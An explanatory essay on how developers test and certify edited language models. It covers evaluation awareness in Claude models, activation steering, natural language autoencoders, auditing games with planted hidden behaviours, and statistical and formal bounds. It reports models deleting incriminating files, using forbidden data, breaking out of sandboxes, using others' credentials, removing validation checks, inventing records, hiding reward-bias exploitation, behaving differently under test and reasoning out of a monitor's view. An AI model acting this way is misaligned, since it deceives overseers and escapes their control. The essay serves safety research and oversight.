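Testers can measure stated awareness by counting the replies in which a model writes that it is being tested. Unstated awareness appears only in the model's internals. The white-box section of Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes a search for it.

The researchers compared sparse-autoencoder features in a snapshot from early in post-training with those in the final model. On tests for misbehaviour, features for suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text and AI safety were more active in the final model. Features for harmful AI characters were less active, which suggests that post-training also improved the model in ways unrelated to recognising tests.

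They also exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and an older model, Sonnet 4, by generating text from the logits

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}})$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the new model, and $\alpha = -1$ gives the old one. A honeypot is an invented scenario that gives the model an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence. With a positive $\alpha$, the amplified model was more likely to call a honeypot a test, and often did so earlier in its reply. In one honeypot, the amplified model called the situation a test but Sonnet 4.5 did not. The logits may therefore reflect some awareness that the text does not show, although exaggerating the difference might also produce text that reflects neither model.

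To find out whether awareness of being tested affects behaviour, the researchers assembled 14 directions that seemed related to it, ten from sparse autoencoders and four from contrasting prompts. They steered the model against each direction and measured how often it misbehaved.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 states awareness | Misbehaviour, unedited | Highest rate after suppression | Sonnet 4, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
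| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | |

Steering against any of the 14 directions reduced stated awareness on the honeypots, but misbehaviour rose for only some of them, mostly to between 1 and 5 per cent. The research sabotage test used 50 prompts, so a rate of a few per cent is one or a few prompts, which could be chance.

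Post-training is itself an edit, and the researchers tested how much of its apparent benefit came from the model's awareness of being tested. They repeated the experiment on the early snapshot, which misbehaved slightly more and stated less often that it was being tested. Suppressing awareness raised the snapshot's misbehaviour further than the final model's, in some cases above Sonnet 4's rate on the honeypots. If post-training had only made tests easier to recognise, the two versions should have behaved about equally badly with awareness suppressed. Anthropic concludes that awareness explains only part of the improvement.

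This comparison is fair only if suppression worked equally well on both versions. In the early snapshot, nearly every direction reduced stated awareness to zero. The final model may have behaved better partly because some of its awareness remained.

### Hidden tendencies or side effects

A rise in misbehaviour after suppression may show how the model would act if it did not recognise the test, but it may also be a side effect of changing the activations. Two replies from the Sonnet 4.5 experiments show how hard it is to tell. In one honeypot, the unedited model refused to delete incriminating files, without mentioning a test. The steered model deleted them and wrote none of the reasoning that usually accompanies such misbehaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may simply have impaired its reasoning. In another scenario, the steered model wrote that a policy forbade it to use certain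 personal data, then used the data anyway, so it had not lost track of the rule in that case.

The main control was to steer along ten randomly chosen features with the same strength as the awareness features. This reduced stated awareness less and caused no misbehaviour on the honeypots, which is good evidence that the strength of the steering alone did not cause the rise in misbehaviour. But ten is a small sample. If a quarter of all features could cause misbehaviour, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 6 per cent of the time. The researchers also standardised the lengths of the features but not of the four directions from contrasting prompts, so the control does not match those directions in strength.

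They used random features again in longer audits, in which another model sets up a scenario over many turns and then grades the behaviour. The strongest awareness directions had clearly larger effects than the random ones. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing harmful goals unprompted, and it did not behave worse than Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1 in any condition.

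Comparing an awareness direction with random directions cannot show whether it also has another function. For example, a direction for suspicious content might help a model recognise both staged scenarios and real fraud, so suppressing it would make the model less wary of both. Anthropic thinks its directions are unlikely to have mixed awareness with ethics, because neither the prompts nor the features' descriptions mention good or bad behaviour. But descriptions are a poor guide to side effects, as the "tower" feature in the image classifiers showed.

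This alternative became more pressing with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Anthropic reports, in passages quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that suppression modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever deploys the model, and had limited effects on other tests. Anthropic says the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than the tests suggest, or that asking whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse anywhere. hugobowne's notes on the Claude Mythos Preview card, in *Evaluation Awareness*, describe the same pattern, with little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. This pattern fits a loss of wariness better than general damage, which would probably have affected those behaviours too.

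One way to separate these readings is to apply the same suppression to harmful requests that the model does not take for tests. If the model also complies with these requests more often, the direction must do something besides signal a test. The Sonnet 4.5 experiments did not include this control, and thezvi writes that the Opus 4.6 hypothesis should not be very difficult to test.

Another useful control would be to measure performance on ordinary tasks during suppression. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers chose the steering strength by trial and error and used a classifier to discard garbled transcripts. But a transcript can be fluent even if the steering has made the model worse at weighing consequences. The researchers say the field needs more systematic ways to detect degradation.

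Researchers can avoid the disturbance from steering by studying natural variation between replies. Anthropic checked whether four of the awareness features predicted which of 1,000 unsteered honeypot replies from the early Sonnet 4.5 snapshot would be misaligned. Among replies with no stated awareness, the features did slightly better than chance. This supports the idea that awareness restrains misbehaviour, but the features explain only a small part of the variation in misbehaviour between replies. The effect also need not involve deliberate deception, since recognising a test might simply make ethical principles more salient.

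A stronger check would use a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. Tim Hua describes training models to act differently when they are under evaluation. With such a model, researchers can see whether suppressing its recognition of a test brings out the known behaviour or some other one.

### Reading activations as text

Suppression experiments also need a measure of unstated awareness, to show that the steering removed it. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that turns an activation into a paragraph of English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model. The first, the verbaliser $V$, receives an activation $h$ and writes an explanation $z$. The second, the reconstructor $R$, receives only $z$ and tries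 to recover $h$. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

The finished versions recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations. The loss does not require the text to be true or even readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model to keep it readable.

The explanations often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes were right more often than specific claims, and true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and check them by other means. In one check, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout an explanation, reconstructed activations from both versions and steered Opus 4.6 along the difference. This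 changed the rhyme the model was about to write, but only about half the time.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested by taking 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagging the transcript if the explanation for any of them referred to a test. This method flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never stated any awareness. Stated awareness exceeded 5 per cent only in a blackmail scenario. The method flagged 16 per cent of transcripts in a test for destructive actions while coding, 26 per cent on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1 per cent in conversations with real users of claude.ai.

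Nobody can directly observe whether a model recognises a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed when awareness should have changed. It rose when they steered the model towards awareness and fell when they steered it away. When they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary requests, the measure fell or stayed the same, though some of the falls were within the noise.

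These checks support using the measure to compare tests, but not to say how often a model recognises one. If each token independently had a probability $q$ of being flagged, the share of flagged transcripts would be

$$1 - (1-q)^{50}$$

If $q$ were 0.6 per cent, the method would flag 26 per cent of transcripts when reading 50 tokens from each and 45 per cent when reading 100, with no change in the model. In the blackmail scenario, the method flagged fewer transcripts than the number that explicitly mentioned a test, because 50 random tokens usually missed the short passage containing the mention.

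The evidence is mixed on whether suppression removes unstated awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues re-examined transcripts from the Opus 4.6 audit and found almost no awareness, stated or unstated, on six of nine tests, even without steering. On the other three, stronger suppression steadily reduced both. But thezvi reads the system card as showing that steering had little effect on unstated awareness, at least in some conditions. If awareness survives suppression, good behaviour afterwards is less reassuring, because the model may still be responding to the test.

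### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic reports more evaluation awareness in later system cards. It describes the rates in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and writes that the model, like Opus 4.8, does not always state its awareness. Claude Sonnet 5 states awareness far more than earlier models did, according to its card, and its internal representations also largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic adds that awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

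The newest figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released with Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, and that Anthropic acknowledges this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

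To measure how often awareness of being tested affects a model's decisions, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review each audit transcript and a judge score the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence links awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached this score in 43 per cent of transcripts. The earlier figures were 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5. These figures are not comparable with the 26 per cent for SWE-bench Verified, because that measure required only a reference to a test in one of 50 explanations.

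cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes behaviour, in either direction or size. A high score means that awareness influenced a choice, but the choice might have been the same in ordinary use, or better, or worse. The objection seems right, since what an engineer needs to know is the difference between $m_T$ and $m_R$.

Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by breaking out of the sandbox. Help Net Security reports how often each model used files or credentials from outside it.

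| Model | Audits in which awareness shaped a choice | Scenarios in which the model went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

Greater awareness of being tested probably does not account for most of the sharp fall in breakouts between Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. Awareness did rise between those two models, but Opus 5.5 broke out about as rarely as Mythos 5.2 with almost the same awareness as Mythos 5.1. However, the two columns come from different tests, and a model's awareness may differ between audits and the sandbox.

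### Auditing games with planted behaviours

Researchers can more easily study whether tools that examine a model's internals help an investigator find misbehaviour if they already know what the misbehaviour is. In an auditing game, they train a model to have a hidden behaviour and ask an investigator, usually another language model, to discover it. They then compare investigators with different tools.

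Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training had included invented documents about a supposed Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases in reward models, which score answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal why. To win, an investigator had to find out that the model knew it was exploiting known biases, rather than only spot the odd recipes.

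Anthropic reports that investigators without access to the training data won between 12 and 15 per cent of the time with an NLA, and less than 3 per cent of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They could reveal a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of reward-model bias.

The advantage depended on the set-up. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model revealed specific biases but not the motive behind them. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that investigators found. When investigators could search the pre-training texts, they often found the Oxford documents almost at once, and the NLA added nothing. The NLA also started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the study. Its success may therefore reflect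 knowledge stored in the verbaliser as well as the activation it was given.

*AuditBench* (2026) compares tools for investigating models in which behaviours were planted in different ways. The investigator makes ten guesses and succeeds if any matches the planted behaviour. The most successful tools helped the investigator question the model more systematically, without examining the model's internals. White-box tools, which do examine the internals, were less successful than the best of those tools and improved on the investigator's default abilities only for some models. For one group of models, trained on synthetic documents and then taught not to reveal the behaviour, five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. For models trained on example conversations, success stayed at roughly 34 per cent.

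How researchers planted and hid the behaviour made a larger difference than that. Averaged over all tools, success ranged from 22.2 per cent for the hardest group of models to 51.3 per cent for the easiest. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which judges tools by how much they improve an agent's predictions, cautions that narrow fine-tuning produces these planted behaviours and that the tools' benefit may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

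An internal tool has helped investigate at least one behaviour that nobody had planted. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training examples, and they later found some in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They did not compare this with an investigation by conversation alone, so it is unclear how much time the NLA saved.

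## What tests and proofs can establish about an edit

Suppose an engineer edits a model to stop a behaviour, runs 3,000 prompts and sees no failures. If the prompts are independent and each fails with probability $p$, a clean test of $n$ prompts has probability $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound $p_u$ is the failure rate at which a clean test would be unlikely, with a probability of only $\alpha = 0.05$. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives it for small clinical trials in which no patient has an adverse event:

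$$(1-p_u)^n = \alpha, \qquad p_u = 1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

If an edited model passes all 3,000 test prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate, $p_u$, is about 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A model with that failure rate would fail about 1,000 times in a million requests. To lower the bound to one in a million, the engineer would need about three million prompts without a failure.

The bound covers only failures that the grader detects. If a grader detected only 57.5 per cent of failures, as Khan and colleagues' keyword test did with refusals, the bound would rise to 0.17 per cent.

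### When the test differs from use

The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent draws from the requests the model will receive. If the prompts are 300 questions, each worded ten ways, and all ten wordings pass or fail together, the test has only 300 independent draws and the bound is 1 per cent. People who want the model to misbehave look for prompts that the test lacks. A test with no failures can also be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently.

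The bound also fails when an engineer tests several edits and picks one that passes. An edit that fails on 0.1 per cent of prompts has a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. If the engineer tests 20 such edits, each on new prompts, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes. An agent that keeps revising its edit creates a similar problem, unless someone tests the final version on prompts that were not used to choose it.

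Sampling one reply per prompt is enough to bound the average failure rate, but it gives little information about any single prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some queries produce a harmful reply only after 10,000 or more attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each query's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. They extrapolated this trend to forecast failures at up to 1,000 times the volume they had tested, though the trend is not guaranteed to hold.

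Proving that a failure remains is easier than proving that it is gone. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, add up the exact probabilities of the harmful replies they find for one prompt. If the harm classifier is right, the total is a lower bound on the true probability of harm. To find harmful replies faster, they steer the search along the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless replies. If that direction is poor, they find fewer harmful replies and the bound is weaker, but it still holds.

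For an edit, one often wants to know whether it made failures rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how likely a clean test is at two failure rates, $p_1$ before the improvement and $p_0$ after it:

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n$$

With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, $\Lambda$ is 0.77, so a clean test is almost as likely without the improvement as with it. With rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent, $\Lambda$ is 0.07, so a clean test is good evidence that the rate has halved.

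A test that better separates safe models from unsafe ones can replace many prompts. In Kaur's illustration, an attack succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. One failed attack is then about as strong evidence of safety as 4,400 clean prompts at the rarer pair of rates. An attack that succeeds against 90 per cent of both groups gives no evidence either way.

### Removal and preservation over a region

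A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, prove what some edits do to small networks. Their basic case has one hidden layer:

$$g_h(x) = b_h + \sum_j W_{hj}\,\rho(z_j(x)), \qquad \rho(z) = \max(0,z)$$

Each $z_j$ is a weighted sum of the inputs plus an offset, and the function $\rho$, called a ReLU, turns negative values into zero. There is one output $g_h$ for each skill $h$, and a positive value means that the skill is active. After an edit, removal of skill A and preservation of skill B mean that

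$$g_A(x)\le 0 \text{ on } R_A, \qquad g_B(x) > 0 \text{ on } R_B^{+}, \qquad g_B(x)\le 0 \text{ on } R_B^{-}$$

for every $x$ in each region. $R_A$ is where skill A used to respond, $R_B^{+}$ is where B should respond, and $R_B^{-}$ is where it should not.

Since a ReLU consists of two straight pieces, a solver can either find an input that violates one of these claims or prove that none exists. Uddin and colleagues then enlarge the region until the claim fails. The certified radius is the largest radius at which the claim still holds.

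Removal in this sense only requires the output to stay at or below zero. In a network whose skills shared neurons, the solver proved that skill A had been removed, but the input feature behind A could still change A's output by up to 10, compared with 63 before the edit. The network still used information about the removed skill, just as an unlearned model can keep facts it no longer outputs.

### A skill that survives between the test points

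Uddin and colleagues also prove that a fixed set of tests can never establish removal over a continuous region. Their Proposition 3 holds that for any finite list of test inputs, there is a network whose edit passes all of them while skill A survives somewhere in between. The proof builds a narrow tent from three ReLUs:

$$\mathrm{tent}(x) = \beta\big[\rho(x-(c-w)) - 2\rho(x-c) + \rho(x-(c+w))\big]$$

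Here $x$ is one of the inputs. The function is zero up to $c-w$, rises to $\beta w$ at $c$, returns to zero at $c+w$ and stays there. They choose $c$ and $w$ so that this tent fits between two neighbouring test points. They then add it to A's output and lower that output everywhere by $\beta w/2$, half the tent's height.

Before the edit, the main neurons for skill A keep its output well above zero throughout the region, so the tent makes no visible difference. Ablating those neurons leaves

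$$g_A(x) = \mathrm{tent}(x) - \tfrac12\beta w$$

which is negative at every test point but positive within $w/2$ of $c$.

In their example, the tent is 0.6 high, so the output is −0.3 at the test points and 0.3 at the peak. Skill A appeared to be gone at all 40,401 points of a 201 × 201 grid and on 300 random inputs. The solver confirmed that skill B was intact, but found an input on which A was still active. A had survived in a band 0.0006 wide, between grid points 0.002 apart.

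Choosing each test input in response to earlier answers does not help if the procedure is deterministic. Someone could run it on a model without the skill, note which inputs it uses, and add a tent (a narrow bump in the model's output) between them. The altered model gives the same answers on those inputs, so the procedure will choose the same inputs again and must approve the altered model if it approved the original.

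This argument doesn't apply to random tests, because nobody can place the tent after seeing the inputs. The grid spans a region 0.4 wide, so a uniformly random input hits the band with probability 0.0015, and 3,000 such inputs would all miss it only about 1 per cent of the time. Random tests can therefore bound the size of a surviving pocket, but they cannot prove that there is none. The proposition also doesn't cover white-box analysis, such as the solver, which reads the weights.

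Because the proposition allows the network to be chosen after the tests, it doesn't show that ordinary edits often hide such a gap. To look for natural cases, Uddin and colleagues searched 80 trained models for each number of inputs from two to five. They found none with two or three inputs, and three among the 160 models with four or five. Each of the three passed tests on a full grid and 1,000 random inputs, as well as the checks on skill B. None of two million random inputs landed in the surviving pockets either, so by the zero-failure formula the pockets occupy at most 1.5 millionths of the input space. A pocket that small would hardly matter under random use, but someone searching for it could still find it.

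Unlike these networks, language models receive discrete tokens from their users. There may be no possible prompt between two points, and testing every prompt would in principle settle the question. In practice, there are too many prompts to test, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ prompts of just ten tokens.

### Why steering disturbs a second skill

In the network with one hidden layer, ablating neurons that skill B does not use leaves B's output exactly the same on every input, because no term in its sum changes. Steering usually adds a vector to all the hidden neurons, including the ones B uses. With dose $s$ and direction $\hat v$, it shifts B's output by

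$$s\,\kappa(x), \qquad \kappa(x) = \sum_{j\ \text{active at}\ x} W_{Bj}\,\hat v_j$$

until the dose is large enough to switch some neuron on or off. Suppose B's output is 2 and depends on two active neurons with weights 1 and −0.5, and the direction's entries for them are −0.2 and 0.4. Then $\kappa$ is −0.4. A dose of 1 lowers the output to 1.6, and a dose of 5 lowers it to zero, so the skill fails on that input if neither neuron has switched off by then. After a switch, the output changes at a different rate.

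The difference therefore comes from which neurons the edit changes. Steering only neurons that B does not depend on also leaves B unchanged, and steering A's neurons down until they output zero on every input is the same as ablating them.

Smaller doses can behave oddly. In one counterexample from Uddin and colleagues, three neurons have constant inputs of 1, 2 and 3, and pushing them all down by $s$ gives

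$$g_A = -1 + 4\rho(1-s) - 4\rho(2-s) + 2\rho(3-s)$$

This value is 1 without the edit, −1 at a dose of 1, 1 again at a dose of 2, and −1 at a dose of 3. A dose of 1 silences a neuron that supported the skill. A dose of 2 also silences one that opposed it, so the skill comes back. An engineer who sees the edit work at one dose therefore can't assume that a larger dose would be safer, although the skill can't come back this way if all the steered neurons support it.

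In a two-input network with separate skills, steering along a difference of means reduced skill B's certified radius from 0.0996 to 0.0908 at a dose of 4 and to 0.0656 at a dose of 16. In a small transformer, no steering dose removed skill A while preserving skill B. Ablating A's circuit of one attention head and three MLP neurons in that transformer also reduced B's radius, from 0.034 to 0.013. Uddin and colleagues leave the general case of deeper networks open because later layers also respond to the change.

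### How far the proofs reach

Exact proofs soon take too long, because the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of units that switch. For a transformer 8 numbers wide, with one head and six tokens of input, the solver took 40 seconds to prove a claim about every token sequence, and 230 seconds when the token vectors could also vary slightly. At a width of 16, with two heads and eight tokens, it exceeded its five-minute limit.

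The largest model they certified has two layers and is 64 wide, with ordinary softmax attention and LayerNorm. They used bound propagation, which carries upper and lower limits on the activations through the network. This method never certifies a false claim but can fail to certify a true one. It certified removal up to a radius of 0.0091, and an attack broke the claim at 0.03, so the true limit lies between those values. For the two preservation claims, the certified radii were 0.0079 and 0.0098, and attacks succeeded at 0.05 and 0.1, respectively.

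These radii measure changes to the token vectors. Swapping a single token moves the input by at least 2.94, about 324 times the certified radius, so the certified region around one prompt contains no other prompt. A proof for one prompt therefore does not cover its rewordings.

The proof also didn't depend on finding the circuit that carried out the skill. Uddin and colleagues searched the largest model for a set of heads and MLP neurons that they could remove without harming skill B, and found none. They instead blocked attention at chosen positions and certified the effect of that edit.

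A proof also needs an exact definition of the skill. The proofs described above used simple rules, such as whether the input contains more opening than closing quotation marks. Nobody has an equally exact rule for whether a reply helps someone build a weapon, and a faster solver would not fix that.

### What other certificates guarantee

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) offers certificates for much larger models, but they guarantee less. Each certificate records measurements on a fixed list of prompts, with digital fingerprints of the files so that anyone can repeat the calculation. In one example, Andric scaled an MLP layer's output to a third of its size in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The edited model refused 3 of 12 harmful requests, up from none, and still answered all 12 harmless ones. The edit changed the output of the block containing that layer by up to 4.26 and the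 final activations by up to 42.23. Readers cannot tell from these distances which behaviours changed, and the distances apply only to those 24 prompts.

Andric also proves a theorem that could extend such measurements to other inputs. If block $j$ enlarges any difference by a factor of at most $L_j$, an edit that moves block $i$'s output by at most $\varepsilon$ moves the final output by at most

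$$\varepsilon \prod_{j>i} L_j$$

The factors Andric calculated for five of TinyLlama's blocks range from about 160,000 to 600,000. If the factor for each of the six later blocks were only 100,000, the bound would still be about $4\times10^{30}$, while the measured change was 42.

Statistical certificates concern averages. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives a confidence interval for the average effect of an intervention over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions. The interval stays valid even if researchers keep checking the results and stop when they look good, which would make an ordinary confidence interval misleading. In GPT-2 small, Asiaee restored the three name-mover heads on corrupted prompts and needed 110 samples to certify that this recovers at least 90 per cent of the model's preference for the right name. However, ablating the same heads in the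 intact model lowers that preference only slightly because of self-repair, so even a precise certificate for restoring a component does not predict the effect of removing it.

How closely an edited model matches the original also depends on the distribution over which they are compared. Asiaee compared a compressed image classifier with the original while replacing some hidden units' values with those from another image. The two agreed 99.0 per cent of the time when each unit had a 10 per cent chance of replacement, and 68.9 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent.

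A certificate can also be wrong or incomplete because it relies on a mistaken internal finding. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) bounds how often adversarial prompts produce a forbidden kind of image. For violent images from SDXL-Turbo before any unlearning, the bound was 73.7 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence. The bound covers only internal directions that a probe identified, so it does not cover violent images that arise from other directions.

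Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, certify the removal of particular training examples. They fine-tune the model on the remaining data while limiting the size of each update and adding random noise. If $U$ is the resulting model and $V$ is the output of a comparison procedure that never used the deleted examples, then for any set $S$ of possible models

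$$\Pr[U\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[V\in S] + \delta$$

and the same holds with $U$ and $V$ exchanged. With small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the two are hard to tell apart. But if the remaining data also teach a hazardous fact, both models may know it, and the certificate is still correct.

| Evidence | What it guarantees | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean random test | The failure rate is below a bound, at a stated confidence | Requests like those in the test |
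| Andric | The outputs moved by no more than a recorded amount | A fixed list of prompts |
| Asiaee | An average effect lies within an interval, at a stated confidence | A stated distribution of inputs and interventions |
| Koloskova and colleagues | The model is statistically close to one made without certain data | Particular training examples |
| Uddin and colleagues | One skill is absent and another is intact | Every input in a region |

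## Which evidence should decide whether a changed model is released

Neither tests nor proofs fully show how an edited model will behave, so developers have to use incomplete evidence to decide whether to release one. Researchers disagree about which kind of evidence should count most.

On one view, behavioural evaluation should be the main screen. A model harms people through what it writes and does, so testing the edited model's behaviour gives the most direct evidence. Such tests don't depend on an explanation of the edit, so they can expose effects that the explanation missed, and explanations have often missed a good deal. For example, causal traces hardly predicted which layer to edit for a given fact, and ablating the name-mover heads did far less damage than their role implied.

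OpenAI's practice is close to this view. *How we measure alignment* describes three methods, all of which judge a model by its behaviour. Fixed tests check for failures the company already knows about, such as ignoring an explicit denial of permission. Monitoring training runs and employees' use covers a wider range of tasks. Auditor agents with large compute budgets then look for failures that the tests and monitoring would miss, changing the task and adapting to each response. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost data.

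OpenAI also compares models by having each continue the same real conversations, with identifying details removed. This suits edits because the original and edited models start from the same point. If the task involves tools, another language model simulates the tools' responses, but these can contain inconsistencies that reveal the set-up as artificial.

Models can behave differently when they recognise a test, but they don't always behave better in the test. OpenAI found that models which often reason about how they might be evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use. This is encouraging for judging an edit, where the comparison between the two versions matters more than the absolute rate, provided the edit doesn't change how the model responds to tests.

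In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), an early statement of the opposing view, Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who can only query a model cannot examine it thoroughly. With access to the weights, auditors can search for attacks more efficiently, study the computation, and fine-tune the model to bring out hidden capabilities. The attack search and the fine-tuning still end in a behavioural test, which access to the weights makes stronger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts more emphasis on understanding itself, and calls working out what models are thinking a task of "overriding importance".

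A third position is that both kinds of evidence are partial checks. Barez and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as one methodology among many and warn that a partial or mistaken understanding can create false confidence. They also doubt that behavioural safety measures can cope with deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to protect aims it conceals.

Safety cases are one way to combine such evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument consists of claims that need different evidence. For example, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research is assessing four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that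 the models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A test that elicits no subversion supports the second claim but gives little support to the first.

All three positions allow a failed behavioural test to block a release. They differ over whether passing such tests is enough to approve one.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) propose starting from a safety problem and measuring progress on a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. They recommend trying simple methods first and adding complexity only if those fail.

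Their experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. The team spent much of 2024 on them, judging each autoencoder by how well it reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. They improved this score without learning what an autoencoder with a given error could be used for. Proxy tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also performed poorly on unlearning. The team had already announced in an earlier progress update that it was giving autoencoder research lower priority. Nanda and colleagues still consider autoencoders useful for discovering things that researchers did not expect.

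The pragmatic view implies that an internal method for screening edits has to improve the screening decision. It might do so by catching bad edits that a behavioural test using the same resources would miss, or by finding a good edit in fewer trials. Describing a circuit in detail does not meet this standard if the description changes no decision. A steering vector could meet it even if no one understood the circuit around it.

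The post's main example is Anthropic's experiment steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 against evaluation awareness. Nanda and colleagues write that Anthropic's ability to test the model for alignment had broken and that interpretability researchers fixed it. The experiment doesn't fully support this claim, because the steering itself may have caused part of the misbehaviour. It still shows how the two kinds of evidence can work together, since the researchers intervened on the model's activations and then measured its behaviour.

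In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh criticises this change of direction, arguing that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric. He also points out that a tool that puts activations into words can describe thoughts the model never had. A commenter on the DeepMind post objects that nobody could have said in advance what good Newton's or Darwin's work would do. That objection is about how to run a science, so a developer with a model to release next month can accept it and still demand proxy tasks. yogesh's warning about tools applies directly to screening, because a tool that finds planted behaviours may still mislead someone looking for an edit's unknown side effects.

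In an interview with Wiblin, Nanda says he doesn't see a path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. If he is right, developers can't expect an explanation complete enough to approve an edit without tests.

### Anthropic's case for looking inside

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team also moved towards immediate safety work, but its reason makes internal evidence more important. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) expects methods that read only a model's outputs and written reasoning to become less effective, because models will do more of their reasoning without writing it down. He reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6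 Sol's.

The team therefore wants to improve and deploy monitors that read activations directly. It also investigates the causes of unwanted behaviour, including recent cyberattacks by models on real systems. These investigations often depend on what the model was thinking when it acted, which may not be clear from an account of its actions.

Lindsey's argument applies to some behavioural tests more than others. If an agent deletes a file, a tester can see that the file is gone, even if the agent wrote little about it. But the tester loses the reason for the deletion, and any warning from cases where the agent considered deleting a file but didn't. Those warnings matter most for rare behaviour, which may never occur in a test of ordinary size.

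An edit can also make a model harder to monitor. Suppose the original model misbehaves in 2 per cent of tasks and a monitor that reads its reasoning catches 80 per cent of these cases, so 0.4 per cent of tasks involve undetected misbehaviour. An edit halves the misbehaviour to 1 per cent but also makes the model write less about its intentions, so the monitor catches only 40 per cent of cases. A tester who counted only misbehaviour would approve this edit, even though undetected misbehaviour has risen to 0.6 per cent of tasks.

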